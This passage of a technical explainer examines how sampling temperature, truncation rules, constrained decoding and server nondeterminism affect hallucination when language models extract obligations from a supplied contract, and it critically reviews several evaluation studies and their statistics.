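At four rows per contract, that means 550 contracts at each temperature.

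A team can reduce the number of rows needed by running the same contracts at both temperatures and analysing the difference for each row. Some rows are hard at any setting, and a paired comparison removes that shared difficulty. If the scores at the two temperatures have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves both the variance of the difference and the number of rows needed. Miller calls this reduction "free" because it requires no extra output from the model.

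### Why ten runs of one row are not ten rows

Running 220 rows ten times each gives less information than running 2,200 different rows once, because the runs of one row share the same clause, wording and difficulty, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If the temperature is zero and the output is identical every time, the extra nine runs add no information.

Miller separates the two sources of noise. If each of n items runs K times, the variance of the average score is

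[Var(x) + E(σ²) / K] / n,

where x is an item's long-run average score and σ² is the variance between runs of the same item. More runs reduce only the second term. In Miller's example, where the chance of a right answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the items, a second run cuts the total variance by a third and four runs cut it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

Survey statisticians express the same idea as a design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, applies to repeated runs:

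design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1),

where m is the number of runs per item and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same item. With 100 rows, ten runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 1,000 answers contain about as much information as 182 independent ones.

In RIKER's first experiment, for example, the shortest set of documents had about 11 trap questions, and Roig ran each one eight times. One model, Qwen3-Next-80B, fabricated in 40.9% of its answers to them but only 9.6% on a set of documents four times as long, although most models fabricated more as the documents grew. Roig suspected the small number of questions. If the 88 answers were independent, the 95% interval for the first figure would be about 31% to 51%, which seems to rule out chance. If the runs of each question were nearly identical, there would be only 11 observations, and the interval would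 be about 18% to 68%. Even that interval excludes 9.6%, but these 11 questions may also have been unusually hard for this model. In a larger test with 600 trap questions, its rate was 19.9%.

Rows from the same contract are also related, because misreading one definition can cause errors in several of them. On DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error was 3.05 times larger after accounting for the grouping. This correction is unreliable with few groups, and *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum. A study that takes 200 rows from each of ten long contracts therefore provides weaker evidence than one with 2,000 unrelated rows.

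Repeated runs are still useful because they show how much a result varies under the same conditions. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a statistics library for comparing models, one model's scores on two runs with random sampling can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Some noise remains even at a temperature of zero. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, one model's fabrication rate at that setting was 24.01% on one server and 21.63% on another of the same type.

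Researchers sometimes lower the temperature just to make their results steadier. Miller advises against this unless they want to study the low temperature itself. On a true-or-false question with a one-token answer, a model that gives the right token a probability of 0.6 is right 60% of the time at T=1 and always right at T=0. If the probability is 0.4, its accuracy falls from 40% to 0%. Scores on individual questions therefore move to 0% or 100%, and in Miller's example the variance between questions triples. The average can change too. If the probabilities of the right answer are spread evenly between one third and 1, average accuracy is 67% at T=1 and 75% at T=0, though the model's knowledge is the same.

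### Detectors that look for disagreement

Some methods automate Anthropic's suggestion to look for disagreement between runs, which lets them flag likely errors without consulting the source. For example, a model that is guessing the response time in a contract may give 24 hours in one run, two hours in another and one working day in a third.

The best-known measure is semantic entropy. The software samples N answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes

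SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. If seven of ten answers give four hours and three give 24 hours, the entropy is about 0.61 (using natural logarithms). If all ten give four hours, it is zero. But if all ten wrongly give 24 hours, it is also zero, so the detector treats a consistent error exactly like a consistent correct answer.

Consistent errors turn out to be common. Pawar and colleagues tested detectors on seven tasks with up to four models, usually taking ten answers per question at a temperature of 1.0. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions without a source, all the sampled answers fell into one group for 39% of the hallucinated queries. On summaries of financial passages, which the team had filled with similar names and figures, this happened for 99%. The financial task is much closer to filling in a contract table, and there semantic entropy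 was no better than guessing. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, its AUROC was 0.492. (AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

Some of those failures may come from how the answers were grouped, not from the model actually repeating itself. The software grouped answers whose numerical representations were similar enough, and two summaries that differ in a single figure can easily end up in the same group. A version of the measure that uses the degree of similarity instead of groups reached 0.750 on the same summaries with GPT-5.4, but only 0.468 with the older GPT-4.1-mini. Token probabilities also helped in many cases where all the answers agreed, but they can't reveal an error that the model makes confidently every time.

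The accuracy of these detectors depends on the sampling temperature. At a temperature near zero, almost every question gets a score of zero, whether the model is right or wrong. At a high temperature, the model gives varied answers even to questions it usually gets right, so the detector raises false alarms. The best temperature varies with the model and the type of question. Cecere and colleagues tested temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0 on open questions in general knowledge, biology and arithmetic, with five answers per question. For the model Falcon-40B, semantic entropy worked best at 0.6 on trivia and 0.3 on arithmetic. For the smaller Falcon-7B, it worked best at 1.0 on the same trivia.

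Pawar and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.3 to 1.2 and found opposite trends on two tasks for a trained detector that combines disagreement with token probabilities. On AmbigQA, the detector's AUROC peaked at 0.700 at a temperature of 0.5 and fell to 0.461 at 1.2. On HotpotQA, where a model has to combine facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs, it rose from 0.634 at 0.5 to 0.706 at 1.2. One likely reason is that the share of HotpotQA questions with only one group of answers fell from 89% to 79% as the temperature increased, giving the detector more disagreement to use. Each task had only about 200 questions, so the exact peaks are uncertain.

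Cecere and colleagues address this by using a different temperature for each of the five answers, spread evenly from 0.1 to 1.0. On average, this fell 3.77% short of the best single temperature chosen with hindsight, compared with 5.34% for a fixed temperature that had worked well on other models and tasks and 5.85% for one chosen at random. The gain is modest, but the method removes the need to tune the temperature for each task. Their experiment scored correctness on a separate answer generated at 0.1. A team can similarly produce its table at a low temperature and use higher ones only to look for disagreement.

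Higher temperatures can also help detectors that don't rely on disagreement. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on a model's attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. On trivia questions, all the classifiers tested improved as the temperature rose, even though the team kept the numbers of right and wrong answers equal. One possible explanation is that random sampling adds chance errors that look different inside the model from confident ones. If so, the improvement comes from extra errors that are easy to catch, and is little reason to raise the temperature.

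### Chain-of-thought makes some errors harder to detect

A prompt can also affect detection. Cheng and colleagues began with multiple-choice questions, where they could read the model's probability for each option directly. On a set of school science questions, chain-of-thought raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 90.5% to 97.7%. But the AUROC for detecting wrong answers from those probabilities fell from 0.860 to 0.774, and the model was more confident in the errors that remained.

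The main experiment covered 768 settings, combining three reasoning prompts, four models, four datasets, two ways of labelling answers as correct, and eight detectors. In each setting, the team compared a detector's AUROC with and without the reasoning prompt. AUROC was lower with the prompt in 440 settings (57%). If the prompts had no effect, about half would fall by chance, so the tendency is real but weak. The settings are also far from independent, because many reuse the same answers.

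How often detection got worse depends heavily on how the answers were labelled. For seven of the detectors, detection got worse in 66% of settings when the team labelled answers by text match, but in only 53% when it labelled them by meaning. The evidence is somewhat stronger for the news summaries, the only dataset with a source, where the figures were 70% and 60%.

Cheng and colleagues report that detectors relying on a model's assessment of its own answers declined most. In one example, a model gave the wrong title for Walter Matthau's first film. With a reasoning prompt, it added that its answer was based on reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia, and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Repeated sampling still produced the right title in 3 of 15 answers for one detector and 1 of 20 for another. The team concludes that detectors based on disagreement between sampled answers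 decline less. That is true of one of them, which got worse in half of its settings, but the other got worse in 58%, about the overall average.

The decline has two possible explanations. The reasoning may make the model more confident in whatever it ends up saying, including its mistakes, or it may correct the errors that were easy to detect and leave those that were already hard to detect. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but the second would be fairly good news. On the science questions, errors fell from 9.5% to 2.3%, so a detector that had caught 70% of errors before could now catch none and still miss fewer than it used to.

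## How temperature changes which words a model picks

At each step, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The technical term for this score is a logit, and it can be any number, positive or negative. The software turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where z_i is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. At T=1 the temperature has no effect. A lower value makes the leading token more probable and a higher value makes it less probable, a change that *Before and After Temperature* (2026) uses as one measure of how far a setting reshapes the distribution.

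Suppose a model is filling in the clause number for the four-hour response time in the lift contract. It gives a score of 5 to "3" (the right clause), 3 to "4" (a neighbouring clause) and 1 to "9" (which doesn't exist). If every other token scores too low to matter, the probability of the right clause at T=1 is

e^5 / (e^5 + e^3 + e^1) = 148.4 / 171.2 ≈ 87%.

| Temperature | Right clause (score 5) | Neighbouring clause (score 3) | Nonexistent clause (score 1) |
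|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |

Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 makes the neighbouring clause (a misaligned link) about 14 times as likely and the nonexistent clause (a fabrication) more than 270 times as likely, though the fabrication remains the rarer error. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities is exp((z_i − z_j) / T), so raising T increases the probability of the tokens with the lowest logits by the largest factor.

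The formula is undefined at T=0 because it would divide by zero. Software treats that setting as greedy decoding, which sampling approaches as T shrinks toward zero.

### When the wrong token has the highest score

Dividing every score by the same positive number never changes their order. Suppose that after "within" the model gives a score of 2 to the wrong token, "24", and 1.5 to the right one, "four". Greedy decoding then produces "24" on every run. At T=1 the right token has a probability of

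e^1.5 / (e^2 + e^1.5) ≈ 38%,

and at T=2 it has 44%. With only two candidates it can never reach 50%, however high the temperature. So T=0 cannot remove this error, and a high temperature only makes it intermittent, while adding errors wherever the right token was already in front.

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, found much the same pattern in whole answers. They tested four models on programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions about what people believe, typically drawing 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Nearly every question had one of two profiles. Either the model always solved it at T=0 and did worse as the temperature rose, or it never solved it at T=0, improved up to some positive temperature and then declined. On some questions with the second profile, accuracy peaked very close to T=0. These were usually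 easy questions, where a little randomness was enough to move the model off a wrong greedy answer. The study measured correct answers, not hallucination, but its results make it hard to choose one best temperature, because whether raising the temperature from zero helps or hurts depends on whether the greedy answer is right.

### Certainty and knowledge

Temperature has less effect when the gap between the scores is wider. If "24" scores 9 and "four", the right token, scores 3, then "four" has a probability of 0.2% at T=1 and still less than 5% at T=2.

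*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorts hallucinations by certainty and knowledge. Certainty is how strongly the model's probabilities favour the answer it gives. Knowledge is whether the model can produce the right answer to a plain version of the question.

| | Can produce the right answer | Cannot produce the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| High certainty | Certainty misalignment | Uninformed guess |
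| Low certainty | Hesitation | Informed hedging |

They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on two sets of factual questions, without supplying a source. To find out what each model knew, they took one greedy answer and five answers at T=0.5 to each question. On TriviaQA, the models were right all six times on about 66% of questions and wrong all six times on about 30%. Across both sets, the six answers mixed right and wrong for only 3.4% to 5.3% of questions. For the rest, sampling at 0.5 made no difference to whether the model was right. But the answers were at most five tokens long, which left little room for chance errors to build up as they can in a long table.

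Next, the team varied the prompts for questions that a model had answered correctly all six times. The models then answered between 4% and 14% of these questions incorrectly. For example, Mistral-7B had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but with greedy decoding it chose the Pacific when instructed to keep its replies grounded in facts. Between 9% and 43% of such errors were made with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty.

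A separate test supports the distinction between the two columns. When Simhi and colleagues adjusted the models' internal activations in a direction associated with correct answers, they fixed 13% to 21% of the TriviaQA errors the models made despite knowing the answer, and 5% to 7% of the others.

These questions were answered from memory, so the percentages may not carry over to grounded generation. The same reasoning still applies, because a model can misread a clause in its source as confidently as it can misremember a fact. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, a study of prompts for industrial maintenance and software work. They accept that a low temperature makes output more repeatable, but don't count it as a way to reduce hallucination, because it can't correct missing, outdated or wrong associations in the model's parameters.

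### Small risks over a long output

Where the model does have the right token in front, temperature matters a great deal, because a long output offers many chances to slip. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being wrong and the slips are independent, the chance of at least one slip in 500 tokens is

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%.

The per-token chance is very sensitive to temperature. Suppose that at every position the right token leads a single rival by 7 points.

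| Temperature | Chance of a slip at each token | Chance of at least one in 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00008% | 0.04% |
| 0.7 | 0.005% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 0.09% | 37% |
| 2 | 2.9% | Almost 100% |

In this example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 removes most of the risk, and lowering it from 0.5 to 0 removes almost none. Real gaps vary from token to token, so the exact figures mean little, but the risk rises steeply with temperature because of the exponential in the formula.

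Slips are not independent, however, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. If the model writes "clause 4" instead of "clause 3", it may then perfectly copy a quote of fifteen or so tokens from clause 4. All those tokens are wrong for the row, but they follow from a single unlucky draw.

Freeman and colleagues point out that ten items that are each 90% likely to be right have only a 35% chance of all being right if they fail independently. But one misread requirement can spoil everything that depends on it, and they suggest that such clustering can make a fully correct output less likely than this calculation predicts. At a fixed error rate, though, clustering makes a fully correct output more likely. If 40 rows are wrong among 100 four-row tables, independent errors leave about 66 tables clean, while errors that always ruin a whole table leave 90 clean and all four rows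 wrong in the other 10.

The risk is also uneven across tokens. Once the model has started the quote "The Contractor shall attend the Site within", the contract in its input usually leaves little doubt about what comes next. The model has more plausible options when it picks the clause number or the first few words of a quote. If 480 of the 500 tokens carried no risk and the other 20 carried 2.5% each, the chance of at least one slip would still be about 40%, but every slip would be among those 20 tokens.

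*Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025) examined answers to questions with the relevant text supplied, and found that token probabilities were more spread out in wrong answers than in right ones. This is some indirect evidence that token probabilities are concentrated when a model copies faithfully, but the comparison is between right and wrong answers and doesn't isolate copying.

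### Cutting off unlikely tokens

The clause-number example left out the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose there are 50,000 other tokens and each scores −10, which makes each one about three million times less likely than the right clause at T=1. Their combined probability is 1.3% at T=1 but 95% at T=2, where the right clause has 3.4%. This is why output at high temperatures can turn into nonsense even when the model scores the right token well above any single alternative.

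Most software can therefore discard unlikely tokens before the draw and rescale the rest to add up to 100%. There are several common rules:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced, keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches p.
- Min-p keeps tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the leader's.

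In the example with 50,000 extra tokens, top-p at 0.95 keeps only the right clause and its neighbour at T=1, so the model cannot pick the nonexistent clause. If the software applies the temperature before top-p, the same setting at T=2 keeps more than 47,000 tokens. Top-k at 3 excludes the 50,000 extra tokens at any temperature. Min-p at 0.1 also excludes them at T=2, but it keeps the nonexistent clause, which then has a probability of 9%.

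None of these rules can remove the most likely token. In the case where "24" has a probability of 62% and "four" has 38%, top-p at 0.6 keeps only "24", so the model always makes the error. Someone who leaves the temperature at 1 but sets a strict top-p may in effect be using greedy decoding without realising it.

Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) compared the rules in *Control the Temperature* on three sets of mathematics problems, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and no source documents. No rule was clearly best, and accuracy fell with every rule as the temperature rose. To find where sampling caused errors, they took correct solutions from greedy decoding, replaced one token with a sampled alternative, and completed the rest greedily. In one problem, replacing "20" with "30" at the start of a calculation changed the final answer from 115 to 105.

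They then trained a small classifier to recognise these risky positions, so that the software could decode greedily there and sample elsewhere. This gave a better combination of accuracy and variety than min-p alone, mainly at temperatures above 0.5. The design favours greedy decoding because the classifier was trained only on problems that greedy decoding had solved, which included no positions where sampling would have corrected a wrong answer. For a contract table, the same idea would mean using a temperature of zero for numbers and quotes and a higher one for the plain-language description of the obligation, where several wordings are equally good.

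### Forcing the output into a fixed form

Constrained decoding goes further and removes tokens that would break a rule, however probable they are. The developer specifies the form of the output, such as a JSON object with three named fields, and at each step the software sets the probability of every token that would violate it to zero. A finished output will have the required form, but one that reaches the length limit before finishing is still a format failure.

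A developer can restrict the contents as well as the punctuation. If the clause number must be between 1 and 6, the model cannot produce "9", and the probability of the right clause in the first example rises from 87% to 88% at T=1. But if the model has already written an invented duty to hold insurance, the restriction forces it to attach that duty to a real clause, unless the form also allows an answer such as "none". A program would have caught a fabricated clause number, but someone has to read the text to catch a plausible link to a real clause.

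Similarly, the software can limit the quote field to exact text from the contract. Every quote would then be genuine, but it could still come from the wrong clause. Constrained decoding guarantees the output's form, and sometimes that the cited item exists, but never that the source supports the statement.

### Why a temperature of zero still gives different outputs

On real servers, the same request at T=0 (greedy decoding) often gives different text, although in theory the output should be the same every time. Greedy decoding can also get stuck repeating a phrase.

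*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that a user's output depends slightly on how busy the server is. Servers process requests from many users together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the processor adds numbers. The order matters because computers round the result of every addition. With 0.1 + 10^20 − 10^20, a computer that does the addition first gets 0, and one that does the subtraction first gets 0.1. The usual explanation for the variation is that graphics processors do many calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable order. The paper argues that this is mostly wrong, because the calculations a model uses to generate text normally keep the same order when the whole workload is the same.

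To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at T=0 to Qwen3-235B, a large open model. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the team rewrote the software so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were the same. The fix slows generation. In a test on a smaller model, the time for 1,000 short answers rose from 26 to 42 seconds.

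Rounding errors are tiny, so they can change the greedy choice only when two tokens have almost the same score. Switching between the two birthplaces is harmless because Queens is part of New York City, but switching between clauses 3 and 4 would matter. A changed token also changes the input for every token after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of processors can also alter the output. It reports that the problem is especially severe in reasoning models, where a small early difference can lead to a different chain of reasoning and a different answer. Effects like these are a likely reason that one model's fabrication rate in Roig's document tests differed by more than two points between two servers at T=0.

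### Lowering the temperature where the source matters

A single temperature for a whole table is a compromise between fields that need precision and fields that allow variety. In *KL-Divergence Guided Temperature Sampling*, Chang, Reitter and colleagues (2023) proposed setting the temperature separately for each token, according to how much the source affects the prediction.

At each step, the software computes the next-token probabilities twice, once with the source in the input (p) and once without it (q). It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

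KL(p‖q) = Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i),

which is zero when the two predictions are identical and grows as they move apart. It then sets the temperature to

T = T₀ × (1/2)^(KL/σ),

where T₀ is the starting temperature and σ is the amount of divergence that halves it. Finally, it draws the token from the prediction that includes the source, at that temperature.

For example, suppose the model gives "four" a probability of 70% and "24" a probability of 30% when it has the contract, but 10% and 90% when it doesn't. The divergence is about 1.03. With T₀ and σ both at 1, the temperature falls to 0.49 and the probability of "four" rises from 70% to 85%. Where the contract doesn't change the probabilities, the temperature stays at 1.

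Chang and colleagues found a trade-off between how varied the output is and how well the source supports it. They report that their method beat top-k and top-p on conversational question-answering and summarisation. Both tasks supply a source, so these results are more relevant to the contract table than the mathematics experiments are.

The method has two weaknesses for tables of this kind. Divergence shows that the source changed the prediction, but not that the model read the source correctly. If the contract had pushed the model towards "ten", the figure from clause 4, the method would have made that error more likely too. The method also gives no protection where the model would have predicted the same words without the source. A thirty-day payment term is common enough that the contract may hardly change the prediction, and the temperature would then stay high for a number that has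 to be exact.

Zhang, Bao and Huang (2024), in *EDT*, object to the cost, because running two predictions in parallel takes roughly twice the memory. Their method uses one prediction and sets the temperature from its entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are:

T = T₀ × 0.8^(θ/entropy),

where θ controls the strength of the effect. A confident prediction gets a low temperature and an uncertain one gets a temperature close to T₀. With T₀ at 0.6 and θ at 0.1, a copied word with an entropy of 0.01 gets a temperature of about 0.06, while the clause number in the first example, with an entropy of 0.44, gets about 0.57. This protects quotes well but does little for clause numbers. It also sits awkwardly with the finding of Troshin and colleagues that the positions where sampling did damage tended to have high entropy.

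The *EDT* experiments covered summarisation, two question-answering sets and translation. For summaries, a fixed temperature scored 12.19, the divergence method 12.18 and *EDT* 11.61 on a measure that combines similarity to a reference text with variety (lower is better). The divergence method was about level with a fixed temperature on the other tasks too. These results aren't much evidence against the divergence method, because the comparison didn't measure whether the source supported the output. The team also raised σ to values between 1 and 3,000 because the original setting gave answers too similar for their purposes, and at the top of that range the temperature barely changes.

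Later work has mostly varied the temperature for other purposes. In *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates*, Kong and Lin (2026) choose one temperature per prompt based on the type of conversation. Their reference points range from 0.3 for rigorous discussion to 1.5 for playful chat. The method did well on open-ended instructions but significantly worse than greedy decoding on school mathematics. Because it sets one temperature per prompt, it also can't give a clause number a different temperature from the wording beside it.

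The comparison of predictions with and without the source has had a longer life outside temperature. Chang, Cohen and Sung (2023), in *Characterizing Tradeoffs in Language Model Decoding with Informational Interpretations*, set the temperature method beside context-aware decoding, which multiplies each token's probability by

(p_i / q_i)^λ

and rescales. Unlike temperature, this can change the order of the tokens. Take the case where "24" beats "four" by 62% to 38% with the contract, and suppose the figures without it are 90% and 10%. With λ = 1, "four" rises to 77%, so even greedy decoding now gets it right. The right token is often close enough to the front for this to work. In the 2025 study of answers with the text supplied, most tokens of the correct answer were among the model's ten most probable.

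*Grounded Decoding* (2026) blends the two kinds of prediction and adjusts the blend at each token, relying more on the retrieved text for dates and names. Its full version produced the fewest separate facts per answer. The paper treats this as a sign of less hallucination, but a shorter answer would also score well on that measure.

*CORTEX* (2026) uses the comparison to find hallucinations after the text has been generated. It flags tokens that the documents barely influenced, and it tracks influence that arrives through earlier tokens. Tracking this indirect influence matters for quotes because, by the middle of a sentence, the words already copied may be enough to predict the rest.

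All of these methods need access to the model's probabilities or its internal calculations, which many commercial services restrict. Users of these services can usually set only one temperature for the whole output, and with some reasoning models they cannot set it at all.

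## What experiments show about temperature when the source is supplied

Most experiments that supply a source have found little change in accuracy or fabrication as the temperature rises from 0 to 1. The clearest problems are endless repetition, which occurs in some models at T=0, and gibberish, which can appear near T=2. Two studies found more hallucination at higher temperatures, but both had weaknesses in how they measured it.

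### Fabrication in 35 open-weight models

The largest of these experiments is *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, which Roig published in March 2026. It covers 35 open-weight models, with between 1 billion and 480 billion parameters, at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. The models answered questions about invented documents generated by RIKER. Roig tested all 35 models with about 32,000 tokens of documents, 26 of them also with 128,000, and 11 with 200,000. He ran every setting eight times, which came to 172 billion tokens.

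The table gives some models' lowest fabrication rates on the trap questions at any of the four temperatures.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08% | 38.82% | 43.29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50% | 56.67% | Not tested |
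| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 78.27% | 85.76% | Not tested |

With 32,000 tokens, the median model fabricated an answer to about a quarter of the trap questions. Only seven of the 35 models stayed below 10% at that length, and none did with 200,000 tokens.

Accuracy at finding facts was a poor predictor of how often a model fabricated. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B answered 91.5% and 90.2% of the single-document questions correctly, but their fabrication rates were 3.4% and 49.5%. Size was not a reliable predictor either. Within the Llama 3.1 family, the 405-billion-parameter model fabricated 26.5% of the time, the 8-billion model 40.0% and the 70-billion model 49.5%. Roig concludes that resistance to fabrication comes mainly from training, which is plausible, but the experiment did not vary how any model was trained. For the lift contract, a model could fill in all four real obligations perfectly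 and still invent a late-payment interest rate if asked for one.

Changing the temperature had much less effect than changing the model. With 32,000 tokens, overall accuracy typically differed by about 2 percentage points between a model's best and worst temperatures, while the best and worst models were more than 72 points apart. A few models were more sensitive to temperature, including Llama 3.1 405B (7.9 points) and Llama 3.2 3B (8.8 points).

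Overall accuracy also covers questions that require counting and adding across documents, so it measures fabrication only indirectly. The paper does not list each model's fabrication rate at each temperature, but two of its tables allow a rough estimate of how much the choice of temperature matters. One gives the rate at the temperature with the best overall accuracy, and the other gives the lowest rate at any temperature on any of the hardware. With 32,000 tokens, the two rates differ by less than one point for 28 of the 35 models, and by at most 3.5 points. Choosing the temperature to minimize fabrication rather than to maximize accuracy would therefore have lowered the fabrication rate very little.

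The paper reports that DeepSeek V3.1's fabrication rate rose from 7.71% at T=0 to 9.79% at T=1 with 128,000 tokens on one type of server. The rate differed more between types of server at the same temperature. With 32,000 tokens and T=0, it was 6.35% on one type and 14.38% on another. Roig suspects that the second type was running an older version of the software that serves the model.

Roig works for an AI vendor, Kamiwaza AI, though none of the 35 models is the company's. Language models drafted most of the paper's text and built its tables from the raw results, and people then reviewed both. Two tables give GLM 4.5 different fabrication rates (1.88% and 1.29%) for what should be the same setting. This discrepancy hardly matters when comparing models, but it is as large as many of the differences between temperatures.

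### Do higher temperatures reduce fabrication?

In the abstract, Roig goes further than "little effect" and states that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models. This would be a surprising result. The claim is based on 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. For each one, Roig recorded whether the best score came at T=0 or at one of the three higher temperatures.

| Score | Best at T=0 | Best at 0.4, 0.7 or 1.0 |
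|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54 (60%) | 36 (40%) |
| Combining documents | 51 (57%) | 39 (43%) |
| Finding facts in one document | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) |
| Avoiding fabrication | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) |

Each of the 90 comparisons sets T=0 against the best of three higher temperatures. T=0 won 42, and the three higher temperatures shared the other 48, an average of 16 each. If temperature made no difference and the four averages were equally noisy, each temperature would come first about 25% of the time, so T=0 would win only 22 or 23. Someone who has to pick one setting can't pick whichever of the three turns out best, so this count is more evidence for T=0 than against it.

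However, the 25% benchmark slightly favors T=0. Eight runs at T=0 are nearly identical, so averaging them removes little of the noise, while eight runs at T=0.7 vary more and their average is steadier. The noisiest of four averages will be the lowest more than 25% of the time, even if the temperatures have no real effect. If the eight runs at T=0 are worth only one independent run, the runs at the other temperatures are fully independent, and the noise is normally distributed, T=0 would have the lowest average by chance about 39% of the time, or in 35 of the 90 contests.

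That case is extreme, but it shows that the fabrication count can establish little. The 42 wins on fabrication are well above 22 but only modestly above 35, and the 90 contests are not independent, because many involve the same model at another length or on another server. The 54 wins on overall accuracy are well above both benchmarks. The counts are fairly good evidence that T=0 is the best single setting for overall accuracy, but weak evidence that it is the best for avoiding fabrication. They are not good evidence that raising the temperature reduces fabrication.

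Many of the wins were probably also very narrow. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 126 trap questions at 32,000 tokens, so one question would be worth 0.8 points. Two servers of the same type differed by 2.4 points at T=0, so a smaller gap between two temperatures could easily be noise, but it would still count as a win.

A fairer test would compare T=0 with each other temperature separately, using the same questions, and report the size of each difference. This could be done with the raw outputs, which Roig has promised to release.

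### Unusable output at both ends of the scale

The evidence against T=0 is much stronger for endless repetition. If the most probable continuation of a passage is the same passage again, greedy decoding keeps repeating it. At a higher temperature, the model will eventually draw a different token and leave the loop. Roig counted these loops as answers that reached the maximum length without finishing.

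| Model and length of documents | T=0 | T=0.4 | T=0.7 | T=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 tokens | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| Qwen3 4B, 200,000 tokens | 13.29% | 12.41% | 11.10% | 8.44% |
| GLM 4.6, 200,000 tokens | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 32,000 tokens | 3.23% | 1.65% | 1.18% | 0.20% |
| GLM 4.7, 200,000 tokens | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

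Unlike the fabrication results, the results on loops point almost entirely one way. In eight of the ten cases that Roig lists, the loop rate fell at every step up in temperature, and in the other two it was lower at T=1 than at T=0. With 32,000 tokens of documents, most models had no loops or almost none, so loops are not much of a worry for a short contract, but they are for a file of several hundred pages. In a table of obligations, a model caught in a loop might repeat the same row until the output ran out of room, and every later obligation would be missing.

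Roig recommends a moderate temperature, 0.4 or 0.7, as often the best balance. That seems sensible for long documents and models prone to loops. For short documents, T=0 avoids a small loss of accuracy with almost no downside. Roig also suggests testing a repetition penalty, a setting that makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. This could suit free text but might not suit verbatim quotes, which have to repeat the source. Some software applies the penalty to tokens in the prompt, which includes the source, as well as to tokens in the output.

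At very high temperatures, models sometimes produce gibberish. In a December 2024 study of clinical trial publications, Windisch and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini at nine temperatures from 0 to 2. In one task, the models read 900 abstracts and decided whether each reported a randomised trial and whether it concerned cancer. GPT-4o always gave a correctly formatted answer at temperatures up to 1.25. The share was 98.9% at 1.75 and 93.3% at 2. In the other task, extracting the number of people each trial had randomised, readable answers fell from 98.7% at 0 to 89.2% at 2, with almost all of the drop above 1.5. GPT-4o mini followed the same pattern.

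Some of the unreadable answers started well, such as one in which the model wrote a plausible number and then fragments of words from several languages. The team had limited answers to ten tokens to stop such output from running on. They ask whether requiring a fixed format would remove the gibberish or turn it into well-formed wrong answers. The second outcome would be worse for a user, because a program that can reject a garbled row will still accept a wrong number in the right field.

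### Accuracy of short answers

Among readable answers, accuracy barely changed with temperature. GPT-4o's participant count was within 1% of the true number for 94.1% of trials at T=0, 93.7% at T=1 and 95.3% at T=2. It correctly judged whether an abstract reported a randomised trial 95.7% of the time at both T=0 and T=2. If unreadable answers count as failures, the share of trials with a participant count within 1% of the true number falls from about 93% at T=0 to 85% at T=2, with nearly all of the drop occurring above T=1.5.

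Windisch and colleagues supplied the source but measured accuracy, not hallucination. A wrong answer could be a number the model invented or a real number from the wrong place, such as the number of people screened. In the contract table, the first would be a fabrication and the second a misaligned link. A one-number answer also gives the model very few chances to sample a bad token, so the flat result up to a temperature of 1.5 doesn't show that accuracy would stay as steady in a forty-row table.

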